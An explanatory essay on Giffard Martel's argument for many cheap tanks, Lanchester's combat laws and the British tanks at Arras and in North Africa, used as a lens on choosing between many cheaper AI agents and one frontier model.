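# Many cheap units or a few good ones: Martel's tank argument and the choice between cheaper AI agents and one frontier model

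## What did Martel propose, and what is the parallel choice in AI?

Giffard Le Quesne Martel (1889–1958) was a British Army engineer who designed tanks, wrote books about them and, from 1936 to 1939, helped run the War Office department that chose them. Encyclopedia writers remember him for preferring a large number of small, simple tanks, enough to swamp an enemy, over a few much more expensive medium tanks. People who build systems with AI now face a similar choice. They can pay for one of the most capable models or spend the same money on many runs of a cheaper, weaker one.

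Martel and his colleagues had to work out what a cheap unit must still be able to do, and what extra numbers can make up for. The same questions apply to the choice between cheaper AI agents and one frontier model. But tanks and AI models have almost nothing in common as machines, so the history of tanks can't settle that choice.

### The one-man tank

Martel had experience of both workshops and staff work. A 1959 obituary, reproduced in *Giffard Le Quesne Martel* on the industrial-history site Grace's Guide, records that he served a year's apprenticeship with the North Eastern Railway at Darlington. He joined the Royal Engineers in 1909. In 1916 he laid out a replica of the British and German trench lines in East Anglia, where the first tank crews trained. That November he wrote *A Tank Army*, a paper proposing an army entirely of armoured vehicles.

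In 1925 Martel built a one-man tank in his garage. It had tracks, a car engine and a speed of about 15 miles an hour, and soldiers came to call this kind of vehicle a tankette. That November, New Zealand's Evening Post reprinted a *Daily Telegraph* report on a private enthusiast's one-man tank as *One-Man Tanks* (1925). The reporter did not name the inventor, but the date and the design fit Martel's. The reporter was already making the case for numbers, writing that the army could have at least 300 of these machines, and perhaps 500, for the cost of one infantry battalion. Their size and agility would make them hard for artillery to hit, and they might even prove the most formidable weapon yet against the larger tank. The inventor also stressed that a small vehicle coming straight at a soldier would frighten him in the personal way that a bayonet charge once had.

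The War Office had Morris Commercial Cars build four test vehicles, and the first arrived in 1926. The Engineer, a trade magazine, reported that Morris used ordinary car components so that the vehicle could also sell as a farm tractor without its military equipment, and civilian sales would lower the cost of the military version. The chassis was standard, and a workshop could bolt on a one-man or two-man armoured body, a car body for reconnaissance or a mounting for an anti-aircraft gun. A second firm, Crossley Motors, built a version with tracks in front and steering wheels behind. Commercial Motor's *An Experimental One-Man Tank* (1927) described it as an experimental vehicle, still under War Office test, that might replace cavalry.

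In 1927 the army ordered eight more of Martel's tankettes. It tested them on Salisbury Plain that year and the next, alongside two-man tankettes from a rival firm, Carden Loyd. The trials showed that one person could not control the vehicle and fire its weapon at the same time, so the army dropped the one-man design and developed its first light tanks from the Carden Loyd machine.

More one-man tanks would not have helped, because each driver would still have been unable to steer and shoot at once. The one-man tank fell below what may be called a minimum capability, the level a unit must reach to do a given job at all, however many units there are. The shortfall was small enough that a second man fixed it, but nobody could have known that from the tank's price.

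### The argument against medium tanks

In the 1930s, the British Army had light tanks for reconnaissance, cruiser tanks for fast mobile action, infantry tanks for slow support of soldiers on foot, and medium tanks for all-round use. The argument for many small tanks concerned infantry support. *Matilda Infantry Tank 1938*, by the tank historian David Fletcher, recounts how exercises after 1929 showed that the infantry would expect tanks to do the slow, exposed job of making the first break into a defended position.

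Martel considered medium tanks too complicated and too expensive to accompany infantry. A large vehicle moving at walking pace would also be an easy target for anti-tank guns. Supporters of the medium tank replied that its crew could fire accurately on the move and so make use of its speed. Martel disagreed. If crews could not hit anything from a moving tank, the speed the army was paying for gained them nothing in the fight, because they would have to halt to shoot, and a halted medium tank is a big target. He thought the money would be better spent on many smaller, simpler tanks, which could arrive together in greater numbers than the defenders could deal with.

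Martel's argument is narrower than the slogan people remember. It covers one job and depends on the claim that tank crews could not shoot accurately on the move. If stabilised guns had let them do so, a main reason for discounting the medium tank's quality would have disappeared.

The clearest statement of the argument from the time is *Crawler Tanks* (1934), which another New Zealand paper, the Greymouth Evening Star, reprinted in December of that year. The writer was the *Daily Telegraph*'s military correspondent, probably Basil Liddell Hart, who held that post in those years. He argued that large tanks were unduly vulnerable because of their size when they supported infantry, especially if they had to go slowly. He added, "As they are costly they are inevitably few." One tank battalion would not be enough for a division's twelve infantry battalions. Many practical soldiers therefore wanted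 the tankette back, he wrote. He then described a new invention, which he understood to be Martel's. It was an "armoured crawler", a motorised box about seven feet long and knee-high, in which a single machine-gunner lay flat.

These are the correspondent's words, so they don't prove that Martel reasoned the same way, but they show that the argument was circulating and that his machines were used to illustrate it. They also suggest that, six years after the trials on Salisbury Plain, he had not given up on the one-man vehicle, although a slightly wider two-man crawler was reportedly also being considered.

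### Who chose the small tank

The War Office faced the choice between many small tanks and fewer large ones before Martel arrived there. According to Fletcher, Major-General Percy Hobart, the Inspector of the Royal Tank Corps, set out the alternatives in 1934. The army could have an inconspicuous tank with moderate armour and a machine gun, in numbers large enough to swamp the enemy's defences, or a larger tank with a cannon and armour thick enough to stop field artillery. The decision lay with General Sir Hugh Elles, the Master-General of the Ordnance, who was responsible for the army's weapons and had commanded the Tank Corps in France during the First World War. That experience inclined him towards infantry tanks in general, and the peacetime budget led him to give the small one priority.

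In October 1935 Sir John Carden, the head of tank design at the arms firm Vickers-Armstrongs, came to the War Office to discuss it. He met Colonel M. A. Studd, the Assistant Director of Mechanisation, who said the design had to be ready within six months and, above all, the tank had to be cheap. The result was the A11, a two-man vehicle with one machine gun, 60 millimetres of armour at the front and a top speed of about 8 miles an hour. Its prototype was ready for testing in September 1936.

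Martel was in the Soviet Union that month, watching manoeuvres. He took up Studd's old post on 21 October, according to *Martel, Giffard Le Quesne* on the site The Generals of WWII. So other people specified the tank that best fits the "Martel argument". The War Office ordered only 139 of them, too few for a swarm. The last order, in January 1939, was for only 19, because by then the War Office had decided to produce an infantry tank with a cannon.

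The preference most likely carries Martel's name because he had been associated with very small tanks since 1925 and, once in office, gave much thought to the infantry tank. He may well have held the view that encyclopedia writers credit to him, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that he originated it as War Office policy.

In *In the Wake of the Tank* (1931), a history of the army's first fifteen years of mechanisation, Martel argued for two kinds of tank, according to *Fall of France, 3* (2010), a blog essay on British armoured doctrine. Heavy, slow tanks, able to withstand machine guns and light anti-tank guns, would occupy the defended position before the enemy's gunners could get back to their weapons. Lighter tanks would then go through the gap, chase the defenders and scout ahead. This is nearly the opposite of swamping a defence with small machines, because the heavy tanks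 go in first.

The essay mixes summary with much of the blogger's own reasoning, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with later evidence. *Battle of the Tanks* (1946), a review in The Spectator, quotes Martel's second book on the subject, *Our Armoured Forces*: "armies have always consisted of two types", the faster troops to pin the enemy and attack where he is weak, and slower, harder-hitting ones to defend or to attack him in strength. The historian Benjamin Coombs covers the years between the two books in *British tank production, 1934-1945* (2011). Drawing on J. P. Harris's standard history, *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995), he reports that Elles and Martel agreed that the army needed both infantry tanks and cruisers. Martel favours a mixed force in all of these sources.

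### The money behind the argument

British ministers had been keeping the army short of money since 1919. That August the Cabinet told the armed services to plan on the assumption that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years, and this Ten Year Rule stayed in force until March 1932. The historian Geoffrey Megargee (2000), in *The Army Before Last*, treats the rule as a symptom of economic and political pressures that outlived it. In 1934 the government halved the army's allocation and doubled the air force's on the recommendation of Neville Chamberlain, who then ran the Treasury. In 1937 Chamberlain, by now Prime Minister, cut another £70 million from the army's proposed spending, and most of the rest had to go on anti-aircraft defence.

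Coombs thinks the government was right to put fighter aircraft first, since an attack on Britain would come by air before sea or land. But this left very little money for tanks. Between 1927 and 1936 the annual sum for tank experiments ranged from £22,500 to £93,750, barely enough to keep Vickers and the state factory at Woolwich working on tanks. In 1933 the army's entire tank requirement was for 18 light tanks. Three years later it owned 375 tanks, of which 304 were obsolete.

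With budgets this small, even a weak argument for cheap tanks could succeed. It is hard to tell how far Elles favoured small tanks because he believed they would do the job better, and how far because he believed they were the only ones he would get. The later change in policy suggests that the budget was the reason. Funding for the tank programme rose from £12 million in 1936 to £36 million in 1939, and as war came closer the War Office turned to the larger infantry tank with a cannon, which Elles had passed over. But fear of war increased the funding and raised the standard expected of tanks at the same time, so the timing does not show which of the two caused the change.

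British tanks were limited by money and also by the lack of a compact transmission that could steer a heavy tank at speed. *Fall of France, 3* reports that a satisfactory one entered service only in the early 1940s. Until then, a tank with thick armour had to be slow, however much the army spent. The real alternative to many simple tanks was therefore a few expensive ones that did not yet work very well. Coombs, again following Harris, attributes the split between infantry tanks and cruisers to designers' failure to produce a suitable all-purpose medium tank before rearmament began. Megargee is more critical. He argues that neither specialised type was as versatile as one good medium tank would have been, and that the British kept the two roles apart after other armies had stopped doing so.

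### The limits Martel set

Martel still wanted the better tank eventually. He thought work should continue on a universal tank, a single design that could both support infantry and fight mobile battles. He disliked splitting development in two, but accepted it because no single vehicle seemed able to do both jobs within the limits of the time.

Martel did not always favour the cheap option once he could influence orders. At the Soviet manoeuvres of September 1936 he saw the BT, a fast tank whose suspension derived from the work of the American engineer J. Walter Christie, and he came home and pressed for a British tank with the same mobility. Coombs traces the January 1938 order for 65 A13 cruisers from the Nuffield company to his efforts. An A13 had a crew of four, an anti-tank gun and a 340-horsepower engine, nearly five times as powerful as the 70-horsepower Ford in the A11, so it did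 not suit a plan to overwhelm an enemy with numbers on a small budget. The speed also reduced reliability. The War Office's Mechanization Board reported in 1937 that the Soviet tanks ran dependably only for short periods.

According to an unsigned article on the history site Weapons and Warfare, Martel returned from the Soviet Union and began to design a full-sized medium tank, nicknamed the "Monster". He and a small group of allies lobbied for it for about a year, while Elles and the Director of Mechanisation, Alexander Davidson, opposed it. After much redesign it became the A14, a 29-ton prototype with a crew of six. The article is not a strong source. It credits the Christie suspension to General Archibald Wavell, who was on the same trip, whereas Coombs credits it to Martel on the basis of official records. If the article is right about the Monster, Martel spent much of 1937 campaigning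 for a medium tank, even though he was famous for preferring small ones.

This is less contradictory than it sounds. Martel preferred many cheap tanks for one particular job, at a time when good tanks were unaffordable or did not exist, and he still wanted good ones. Anyone who applies his argument elsewhere should check whether similar conditions hold.

### The choice in AI

The AI models in this comparison are mostly language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce their own text, including computer code. They read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, and usually also one of the most expensive to run. A cheaper model costs much less per token than the frontier models of the same date and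 is usually less capable, though one released this year may well be better than the frontier model of a year or two ago.

A model that only answers questions is of limited use for long jobs, so for these, developers run the model in a loop. The model takes an action, such as editing a file or searching the web, then uses the result to choose the next one. A model run this way is called an agent. Several agents that work on one task and exchange messages or share files make up a multi-agent system.

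If a cheaper model costs a tenth as much per token as a frontier model, ten attempts by the cheaper model cost the same as one by the frontier model, provided that all the attempts are equally long. Like the *Telegraph*'s sum about the infantry battalion, this calculation counts units but leaves out what each one can do. It can also get the cost wrong. A weaker agent may go off track, repeat itself and use far more tokens on the same job, and a checker then has to find the right answer among the ten. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a suite of software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a person or another model.

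People use the phrase "many cheaper agents" for at least three different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One arrangement is to repeat the task. Every agent attempts the whole job alone and hands in an answer, and the checker picks a winner. A programmer might have forty copies of a cheap model try to fix the same bug and keep the first fix that passes the tests. This requires a trustworthy checker and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. If the model cannot do the job at all, all forty copies will fail, and the buyer has the same problem as with the one-man tank. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest to the swarm in the slogan, since many similar units attempt one objective in the hope that some succeed.

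Another option is to divide the task. A planner agent splits the job into pieces and makes the design decisions, and worker agents carry out one piece each. Division can let models complete a job that none of them could manage whole, much as adding a second crewman made the tankette workable by splitting a job that was too much for one man. It also creates problems. The pieces have to fit together, every message between agents uses tokens, and a bad decision by the planner spoils the work of all the workers.

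The last option is to mix strong and cheap models. A frontier model might do the planning while cheaper models do most of the work. Or a cheap model might try every task first, with the frontier model used only when the checker rejects the result. In both cases the cheap models supplement the frontier model rather than replace it. This arrangement is probably the closest to what Martel argued for in his books, where a harder-hitting type of tank and a faster type each do what suits them.

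Builders can combine these arrangements. For example, a frontier model can divide a job among cheaper models and have each attempt its piece five times. But the evidence for each arrangement has to be weighed separately. If fifty attempts at a mathematics problem by a weaker model beat one attempt by a better model, that is very weak evidence that fifty agents can write one large program together.

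The comparison with tanks fails in some important ways. Large numbers of tanks can overwhelm a defence because a gun crew can fire at only one at a time, so each additional tank makes the attack easier for the others. Repeated attempts at a hard problem don't help each other in this way, and the tenth is as difficult as the first. Five hundred copies of a model have also had the same training and are liable to make the same mistake, whereas five hundred tanks have different crews. In another respect, the case for numbers is much stronger in AI, because a failed attempt by an agent working on a test copy uses some tokens and time, while a failed attack by a tank can kill its crew.

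A product that looks to its user like a single frontier model may run several attempts in parallel and return only the best, or hand parts of the job to smaller models without showing the user. A test of "one frontier model" against "many cheaper agents" may then be comparing two groups. In that case, a fair comparison has to measure the tokens, computation or money each side used, not the number of agents.

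## How does numerical advantage trade against quality in combat?

A buyer choosing between thirty cheap tanks and ten good ones needs to know how much better the good ones must be to make up for their smaller number. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer F. W. Lanchester (1916) worked out two answers, which depend on how the units fight. If every unit can shoot at any enemy it chooses, a tank that costs three times as much has to be nine times as effective to be worth its price. If units fight one to one, or fire without aiming at a particular enemy, it only has to be three times as effective.

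### Aimed fire and the square law

Lanchester started with hand-to-hand fighting. In a line of men with swords, each man faced roughly one opponent. A general who sent twice as many men to one part of the field got few extra men into the fight, because the rest had to wait behind. If the two sides fought equally well, they lost about equal numbers, however the general arranged the battle.

Guns let many men attack one. Suppose that a Blue force of B men fights a Red force of R men, and everyone can aim at anyone. Each man puts a certain number of enemies out of action per minute, so each side loses men in proportion to the number of people shooting at it:

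dB/dt = −cR

dR/dt = −kB

Here dB/dt is the rate at which Blue's numbers change, c is the number of Blues that one Red puts out of action per minute, and k is the number of Reds that one Blue does. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves kB dB = cR dR. Adding up both sides over the course of the battle gives

kB² − cR² = constant

If the constant is positive, Blue still has men when Red has none. If it is zero, kB² equals cR² and neither side wins, because the two forces shrink in the same proportion. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Lanchester called this the N-square law.

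In one of his examples, 1,000 Blues catch 500 equally good Reds and destroy them, with 866 Blues left. The 866 then meet another 500 Reds and finish with 707. Blue has lost 293 men and destroyed a force as large as the one it started with.

Numbers count twice because an extra man adds his own fire and also gives the enemy another target, so each of his comrades draws a smaller share of the enemy's fire and lasts longer. A better weapon adds only fire. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who can do as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen. By the square law, it takes 250 of these gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, although about 63 would match the battalion's firepower. Each of the 250 draws the fire that would have been spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long and does only as much damage before he is hit as four riflemen would.

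### Unaimed fire and the linear law

At long range, soldiers often fire at a ridge or a trench without seeing anyone in it. The more men there are in the target area, the more of these shots hit somebody, so losses depend on the size of both forces:

dB/dt = −cRB

dR/dt = −kBR

Dividing again gives k dB = c dR, so kB − cR stays constant and the forces tie when kB = cR, which is the linear law. An extra man still adds his fire, but he no longer protects his comrades by drawing shots away from them. One-to-one duels lead to the same rule, because equal numbers fight at any moment and only skill affects the ratio of losses.

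The two sides' tactics can determine which law applies. Lanchester set 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen, giving the gunners the same sixteen-to-one advantage as before. At long range the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and run out first. They should charge to close range, because even if they lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000.

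### What £180,000 would have bought

Coombs gives the basic price of each British tank in the first year the army ordered it, plus a 1938 price for the light tank. The A12 Matilda, which followed the A11, was a larger infantry tank with a cannon. Ten Matildas would have cost £180,000, and the last two columns show how effective each had to be, compared with one cheaper tank, for the ten to match the number of that type the same money would have bought.

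| Tank and year of price | Price | Number for £180,000 | Crew for all of them | Break-even, square law | Break-even, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tank, 1938 | £4,000 | 45 | 135 | 20.25 times | 4.5 times |
| A11, 1937 | £6,000 | 30 | 60 | 9 times | 3 times |
| A13 cruiser, 1938 | £12,000 | 15 | 60 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| A12 Matilda, 1938 | £18,000 | 10 | 40 | – | – |

To match the A11s that the same money would buy, Matildas must be better by the ratio of the two tanks' prices under the linear law, and by the square of that ratio under the square law. If a Matilda costs three times as much as an A11, the square law requires it to be nine times as effective. Thirty A11s then have a strength of 30² × 1, or 900, and ten Matildas have 10² × 9, also 900.

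The comparison also works for two fleets of British tanks that face the same enemy rather than each other. "Effectiveness" then means how fast a tank destroys the enemy, divided by how fast the enemy destroys it. A Matilda that did three times the damage and was three times as hard to knock out would be nine times as effective.

Coombs suggests that the Matilda cost three times as much as the A11 partly because it was more complex and partly because its builder, Vulcan Foundry, was new to making complete tanks, while the A11 came from the experienced Vickers. He could not separate the two causes because no full breakdown of costs survives. If practice had cut the Matilda's price by a third, to £12,000, the budget would have bought fifteen, and the quality advantage each needed under the square law would have fallen from nine to four, because the law squares the price ratio.

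### Where the arithmetic breaks

The A11 carried a single rifle-calibre machine gun, which could not pierce the armour of a tank like the Matilda. Its effectiveness against such a tank was zero, and multiplying zero by 30² or even 3,000² still gives zero. The one-man tank also fell below the minimum capability, but for the A11 that minimum depended on the target. Against infantry with rifles, its gun worked and its 60 millimetres of armour protected the crew about as well as the Matilda's 78, so thirty A11s could well have been the better purchase for fighting infantry.

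The square law also assumes that all units fight at once. If the thirty A11s arrive in three groups of ten, and the enemy destroys each group before the next appears, their strength is 3 × 10², or 300, instead of 900. Each Matilda then needs to be only three times as effective as an A11, so the A11s lose the extra advantage that the square law gives to numbers. If they arrive one at a time, ten Matildas would beat them even if each Matilda were only a third as effective as an A11. That last result is rough, because Lanchester warned that his averages become unreliable for very small numbers. He applied the same reasoning to fleets, and calculated that a navy forced to split its battle fleet into two equal parts would need about 40 per cent more ships to be as safe.

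Each unit costs more than its purchase price. Major-General Sir David Henderson, who ran British military aviation, made this objection in his preface to Lanchester's book. Lanchester had compared an aeroplane with a single cavalryman, and Henderson replied that one aeroplane required the work of some twelve officers and men. In the tank example, the 45 light tanks need 135 crewmen and the ten Matildas need 40. Suppose that training, fuel, transport and command add £6,000 to the cost of every tank, whatever its type. The Matilda then costs only twice as much as the A11, and the square-law figure falls from nine to four, so high additional costs per unit favour having fewer units.

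A less obvious limit of Lanchester's rule for mixed forces is that it can't represent Martel's argument for two types of tank, which was that they could do different jobs. Lanchester added up the square roots of the units' individual strengths and squared the total. If a Matilda is worth nine A11s, five Matildas and fifteen A11s come to (5 × 3 + 15 × 1)², which is 900 again. If a Matilda is worth more or less than nine, the best plan is to spend everything on one type. A mixed force never does better than the best single-type force, because the formula treats all units as doing the same job.

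### How well the laws fit real battles

Testing the laws requires daily figures for troop numbers and losses, which armies have seldom kept for both sides. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, used the American capture of the Japanese-held island of Iwo Jima in 1945. He had daily figures for American landings and casualties, and rough estimates of Japanese troop numbers at the start and end. He found that the square-law equations applied.

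Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, measured it using R², the share of the variation in the data that an equation accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Engel's version scored 0.994, which isn't decisive because the best linear version scored 0.90 and a wide range of other equations scored above 0.99. There are no daily figures for the Japanese, so each equation can be fitted with whatever Japanese losses give the best match. The scores also measure fit to the number of Americans still in action, and much of the change in that number came from 19,000 reinforcements, which every version includes as a known input.

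Any estimate of a unit's quality from casualty figures depends on whether one assumes the square law or the linear law. In Engel's square-law fit, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American. The Americans' numbers outweighed that advantage because they began with 2.5 times as many men, and 2.5 squared is about 6.3. In Stymfal's linear fit to the same battle, Japanese and American soldiers were almost exactly equal in effectiveness.

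Researchers later assembled daily figures for both sides in two other Second World War battles, the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the German–Soviet tank battle at Kursk in 1943. They also tested a third rule, the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own size. For the Ardennes, Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined tanks, armoured carriers, artillery and men into one weighted measure of strength and found that the linear law best fitted ten days of fighting. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and concluded that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. Yang, Deng and colleagues returned to the square law and added variables for which side was attacking and when that changed.

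Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the units fighting each day. The linear law predicted daily losses with an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law with 0.54 and the square law with 0.29. These scores are lower than those for Iwo Jima partly because daily losses are much harder to predict than a running total. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others.

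Splitting the Battle of Kursk into four phases, including the attack on prepared defences and the withdrawal, raised the R² of all three laws to about 0.8. But *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) points out that guessing the average loss for each phase also gave an R² of 0.8. Once the analyst knew the phase, the number of soldiers added almost nothing to the prediction of losses.

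Pincombe and colleagues also compared the ratio of Soviet to German losses with the ratio of Soviet to German troop numbers. Under the square law, a side should suffer relatively fewer losses on days when it has relatively more men. At Kursk the Soviets suffered relatively more, with a correlation of 0.70. One explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern. Lanchester's equations also use the number of soldiers to represent the amount of shooting. Pincombe and colleagues found that this was a poor substitute at Kursk, because for most of the battle the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day had no relation to how many German soldiers were in action.

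These tests cover whole campaigns, in which most units were out of range of each other, so the square law might still hold for a few tanks and guns in one field. Air combat should fit the square law better, and Lanchester expected it to fit closely, because pilots aim at individual aircraft and can attack from every direction. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat did not follow a square law at this tactical level either. Numbers clearly matter in war, but there is little evidence here that a Matilda must be nine times as good as an A11, as the square law implies, rather than three times, as the linear law implies.

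### What the model assumes and AI tasks lack

Most jobs that people give to AI agents have no enemy, so there is no attrition, and simultaneous attempts don't add up as simultaneous fire does. A frontier model that costs ten times as much as a cheaper one therefore doesn't have to be a hundred times as good, as the square law would imply, and there is no particular reason to use the linear law's factor of ten either. For independent attempts at one task, the relevant quantity is the probability that at least one succeeds. Attacks on a defended computer network are closer to the combat Lanchester described, since a defender can find and shut down agents one by one.

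Neither the zero case nor the cost of each additional unit depends on an enemy. An agent needs no crew, but someone or something has to start it, give it the relevant files and check what it produces. If that costs the same for a cheap agent as for an expensive one, the real price gap is smaller than the gap in price per token, as it was for the tanks.

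## How did cheap tanks perform in the war?

Between October 1938 and June 1940 British factories delivered 1,725 tanks, of which 1,043 were light tanks. They built so many light tanks because it was the only type they could turn out in volume when the rearmament money arrived, not because anyone had planned to overwhelm the Germans with numbers. The light tank's share fell once the other types were ready. In 1939 the factories built 734 light tanks and 235 cruisers and infantry tanks. In the first half of 1940 they built 140 light tanks and 418 cruisers and infantry tanks.

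The A11, the small infantry tank meant for a swarm, hardly figures in these totals because the War Office ordered so few. According to Fletcher, the two main orders were only about enough for two battalions. The British therefore never tried the swarm as planned, but they did see what happens when designers leave things out of a tank to make it cheap.

### What each economy removed

Coombs gives these specifications for four British tanks and for the American Sherman, which Britain used heavily later in the war.

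| Tank | Weight (tons) | Crew | Main weapon | Thickest armour | Top speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tank Mark VIB | 5.5 | 3 | Heavy machine gun | 14 mm | 35 |
| A11 infantry tank | 11 | 2 | Machine gun | 60 mm | 8 |
| A9 cruiser | 13 | 6 | 2-pounder gun | 14 mm | 25 |
| A12 Matilda infantry tank | 26.5 | 4 | 2-pounder gun | 78 mm | 15 |
| M4A4 Sherman | 31.5 | 5 | 75 mm gun | 75 mm | 24 |

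The light tank was fast and had enough men to run it, but its armour stopped little more than bullets and its machine guns could damage only thinly protected vehicles. The A9 cruiser's gun could destroy most tanks of 1940, but its armour was no thicker than the light tank's.

The A11's designers kept the armour and saved on the gun and the crew. The commander had to fire the machine gun, direct the driver and work the radio. The radio sat in the hull because the turret had no room for it, so he had to duck down and lie almost flat to use it. While he was down there, nobody was firing or looking out of the turret. Martel's earlier one-man tank had a worse form of the same problem.

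The A12 cost three times as much as the A11. Its turret held three men, so the commander could pay attention to the battle while another man aimed and the third loaded and looked after the radio. It also had the 2-pounder, a 40 mm gun, so it could fight other tanks.

But the A12 also had a weakness that had little to do with money. The army never issued explosive shells for its 2-pounder gun, so it fired only solid shot. To silence an anti-tank gun, the crew had to hit the gun or the men around it, whereas an explosive shell only had to land close by. Fletcher reports that some people wanted a gun that could fire explosive shells. The official reply was that the tank's job was to protect infantry from enemy tanks, and no gun in the world was then better at that.

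### Arras, 21 May 1940

On 20 May 1940 German armoured divisions reached the Channel coast and cut off the British army in northern France and the French and Belgian forces beside it. The next day the British attacked south of Arras. Martel commanded the attacking troops, who had 58 A11s and 16 A12s. This was the only battle in which A11s fought in any number.

The plan at Arras was much more modest than the battle's fame suggests. According to *The Counter-Attack at Arras*, a chapter in the British official history of the campaign, the commanders intended a large mopping-up operation to help the Arras garrison block the roads, and they badly underestimated the German forces nearby. Martel's orders were to clear more than forty square miles. Only two infantry battalions went forward with the tanks, although people often describe the attack as the work of two divisions. Most of the troops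 in those divisions were holding other positions.

Many of the tanks had already broken down on long road marches, and many of the rest needed an overhaul. Forces News quotes one complaint that the tank brigade had "marched and counter-marched the better part of 300 miles to fight one action".

Martel sent the force forward in two columns, each with a tank battalion, an infantry battalion, field guns, anti-tank guns and motorcycle scouts. Welsh, writing for the Warfare History Network, counts 23 A11s and all 16 A12s in the right column and 35 A11s in the left. The infantry marched eight miles to their starting positions along roads full of refugees. They had little time to study their orders and none to scout the ground.

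The right column took three villages before machine guns, mortars and a twenty-minute air attack stopped its leading infantry. The left column also fought through several villages, and a small party reached the river that marked the first objective.

The standard German anti-tank gun could not pierce the thick armour of either type of infantry tank, and British tanks drove through the gun positions. Erwin Rommel, whose 7th Armoured Division faced the main attack, recorded that his anti-tank guns were "not effective enough even at close range". He stopped the attack with field artillery and 88 mm anti-aircraft guns, which could destroy both types. Martel had no comparable artillery to suppress them.

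It is hard to say which British tank did which damage. The A11's machine gun was useful against the infantry, lorries and gun crews that the columns met. If a British infantry tank knocked out a proper German tank, it was almost certainly an A12. Rommel's division recorded losing nine medium tanks, several light ones and 378 men, and later estimates of its tank losses are higher. The British took nearly 400 prisoners.

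The next day, only 26 of the 58 A11s and 2 of the 16 A12s were fit to fight, so a larger share of the cheap tanks remained usable. But the losses include breakdowns as well as tanks hit by the enemy, and 16 A12s are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The light tanks did badly. The commanders of both tank battalions rode in them, and German anti-tank guns killed both men. *The Counter-Attack at Arras* reproduces a report by T. Hepple, a junior officer who scouted ahead in another light tank. Three hits broke one of its tracks. He and his crew kept firing from where they had stopped. He tried to report by radio but, as had happened earlier in the day, got no reply.

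Others had the same trouble, because the tank battalions had not had time to recharge their radios or tune them to one another. Officers had to carry orders across the battlefield in person, but the motorcyclists' radios worked perfectly all day. The tanks and infantry were out of touch for much of the action, and no fresh troops were available to hold the ground they had won.

German troops in difficulty could call for bombers and get them. On the British side, the Air Ministry in London chose the targets, and 57 bombers flew from England to find them. The targets had usually moved by the time the bombers arrived. Air reconnaissance was no better, and nobody told Martel's superior, General Harold Franklyn, that six German armoured divisions were crossing the area he was about to attack.

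More A11s might have overrun more guns, but they could not have garrisoned villages or silenced the artillery. Rommel overestimated the British force anyway. He described a battle against "hundreds of enemy tanks", and his maps showed five British divisions. The alarm spread to other German formations, and one armoured division prepared to defend instead of advance. Armour that Rommel's guns couldn't pierce, together with surprise, had the effect that advocates of the small tank expected from numbers.

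de Bretton-Gordon (2026), in *Arras 1940*, calls the battle a tactical defeat with a very different strategic result. The National WWII Museum's *Forgotten Fights* takes a similar view, that the attack failed in its objective but may have helped to save the British army. "May" seems right, since German commanders had other reasons to pause before Dunkirk.

### Tanks without infantry in the desert

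Britain lost most of its tanks in France and ordered replacements in a hurry, some straight off the drawing board. Coombs argues that this was unavoidable, because the army needed large numbers at once and aircraft had priority in industry. These tanks were often unreliable. The Covenanter cruiser overheated so badly that the army kept it in Britain for training. The Crusader, another cruiser, went to North Africa, where heat and grit made its mechanical problems worse.

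The A12 did very well there at first. In December 1940 about fifty of them led the assault on a line of fortified Italian camps, and the defenders' guns could not pierce the tanks' armour. Rommel arrived in February 1941 with German troops and better anti-tank guns, and over the next year and a half he repeatedly beat British forces that outnumbered his own.

Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that the main cause of British armour's poor performance in 1941–42 was doctrine, not inferior tanks, which are a common explanation. In his account, the British began almost every battle of those years with more tanks, infantry and artillery than the enemy, and their tanks were at least as good. But they had built armoured brigades almost entirely from tanks and expected them to win with very little help from infantry or artillery.

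Kuo traces this to the promises that tank enthusiasts made in the 1920s. J. F. C. Fuller, the best known of them along with Liddell Hart, reckoned that one division of the new kind would be worth four or more of the old. This appealed to an army with a worldwide empire to defend and a shrinking budget.

The army's trials before the war should have worried people more than they did. In 1927 an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and beat the experimental mechanised force to its objective. The next year infantry and cavalry, with some tanks and artillery of their own, held the mechanised force to a stalemate. In 1934 an unmechanised division used mines and anti-tank guns to block the retreat of a larger mobile force.

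The enthusiasts had an answer each time. Liddell Hart complained that exercises used cheap flags to represent anti-tank guns. He argued that no division could afford enough real guns to surround itself with them. By the outbreak of war, the planned armoured division had only one infantry battalion, but four became standard later in the war.

Kuo generalises from this to a theory of harmful innovation. He argues that when a military service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, its officers are tempted to gamble on something new that promises to do more with less, and to dismantle what already works before testing the replacement. He draws on historians such as J. P. Harris and David French, who reject the older view that conservative generals held the tank back.

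The German army also had many weak tanks. When Rommel's division invaded France, 102 of its 217 tanks were small types with nothing heavier than a 20 mm gun. These would have fared badly alone, but infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft were there to do what they could not. The Germans also relied more on anti-tank guns than on tanks to stop enemy armour.

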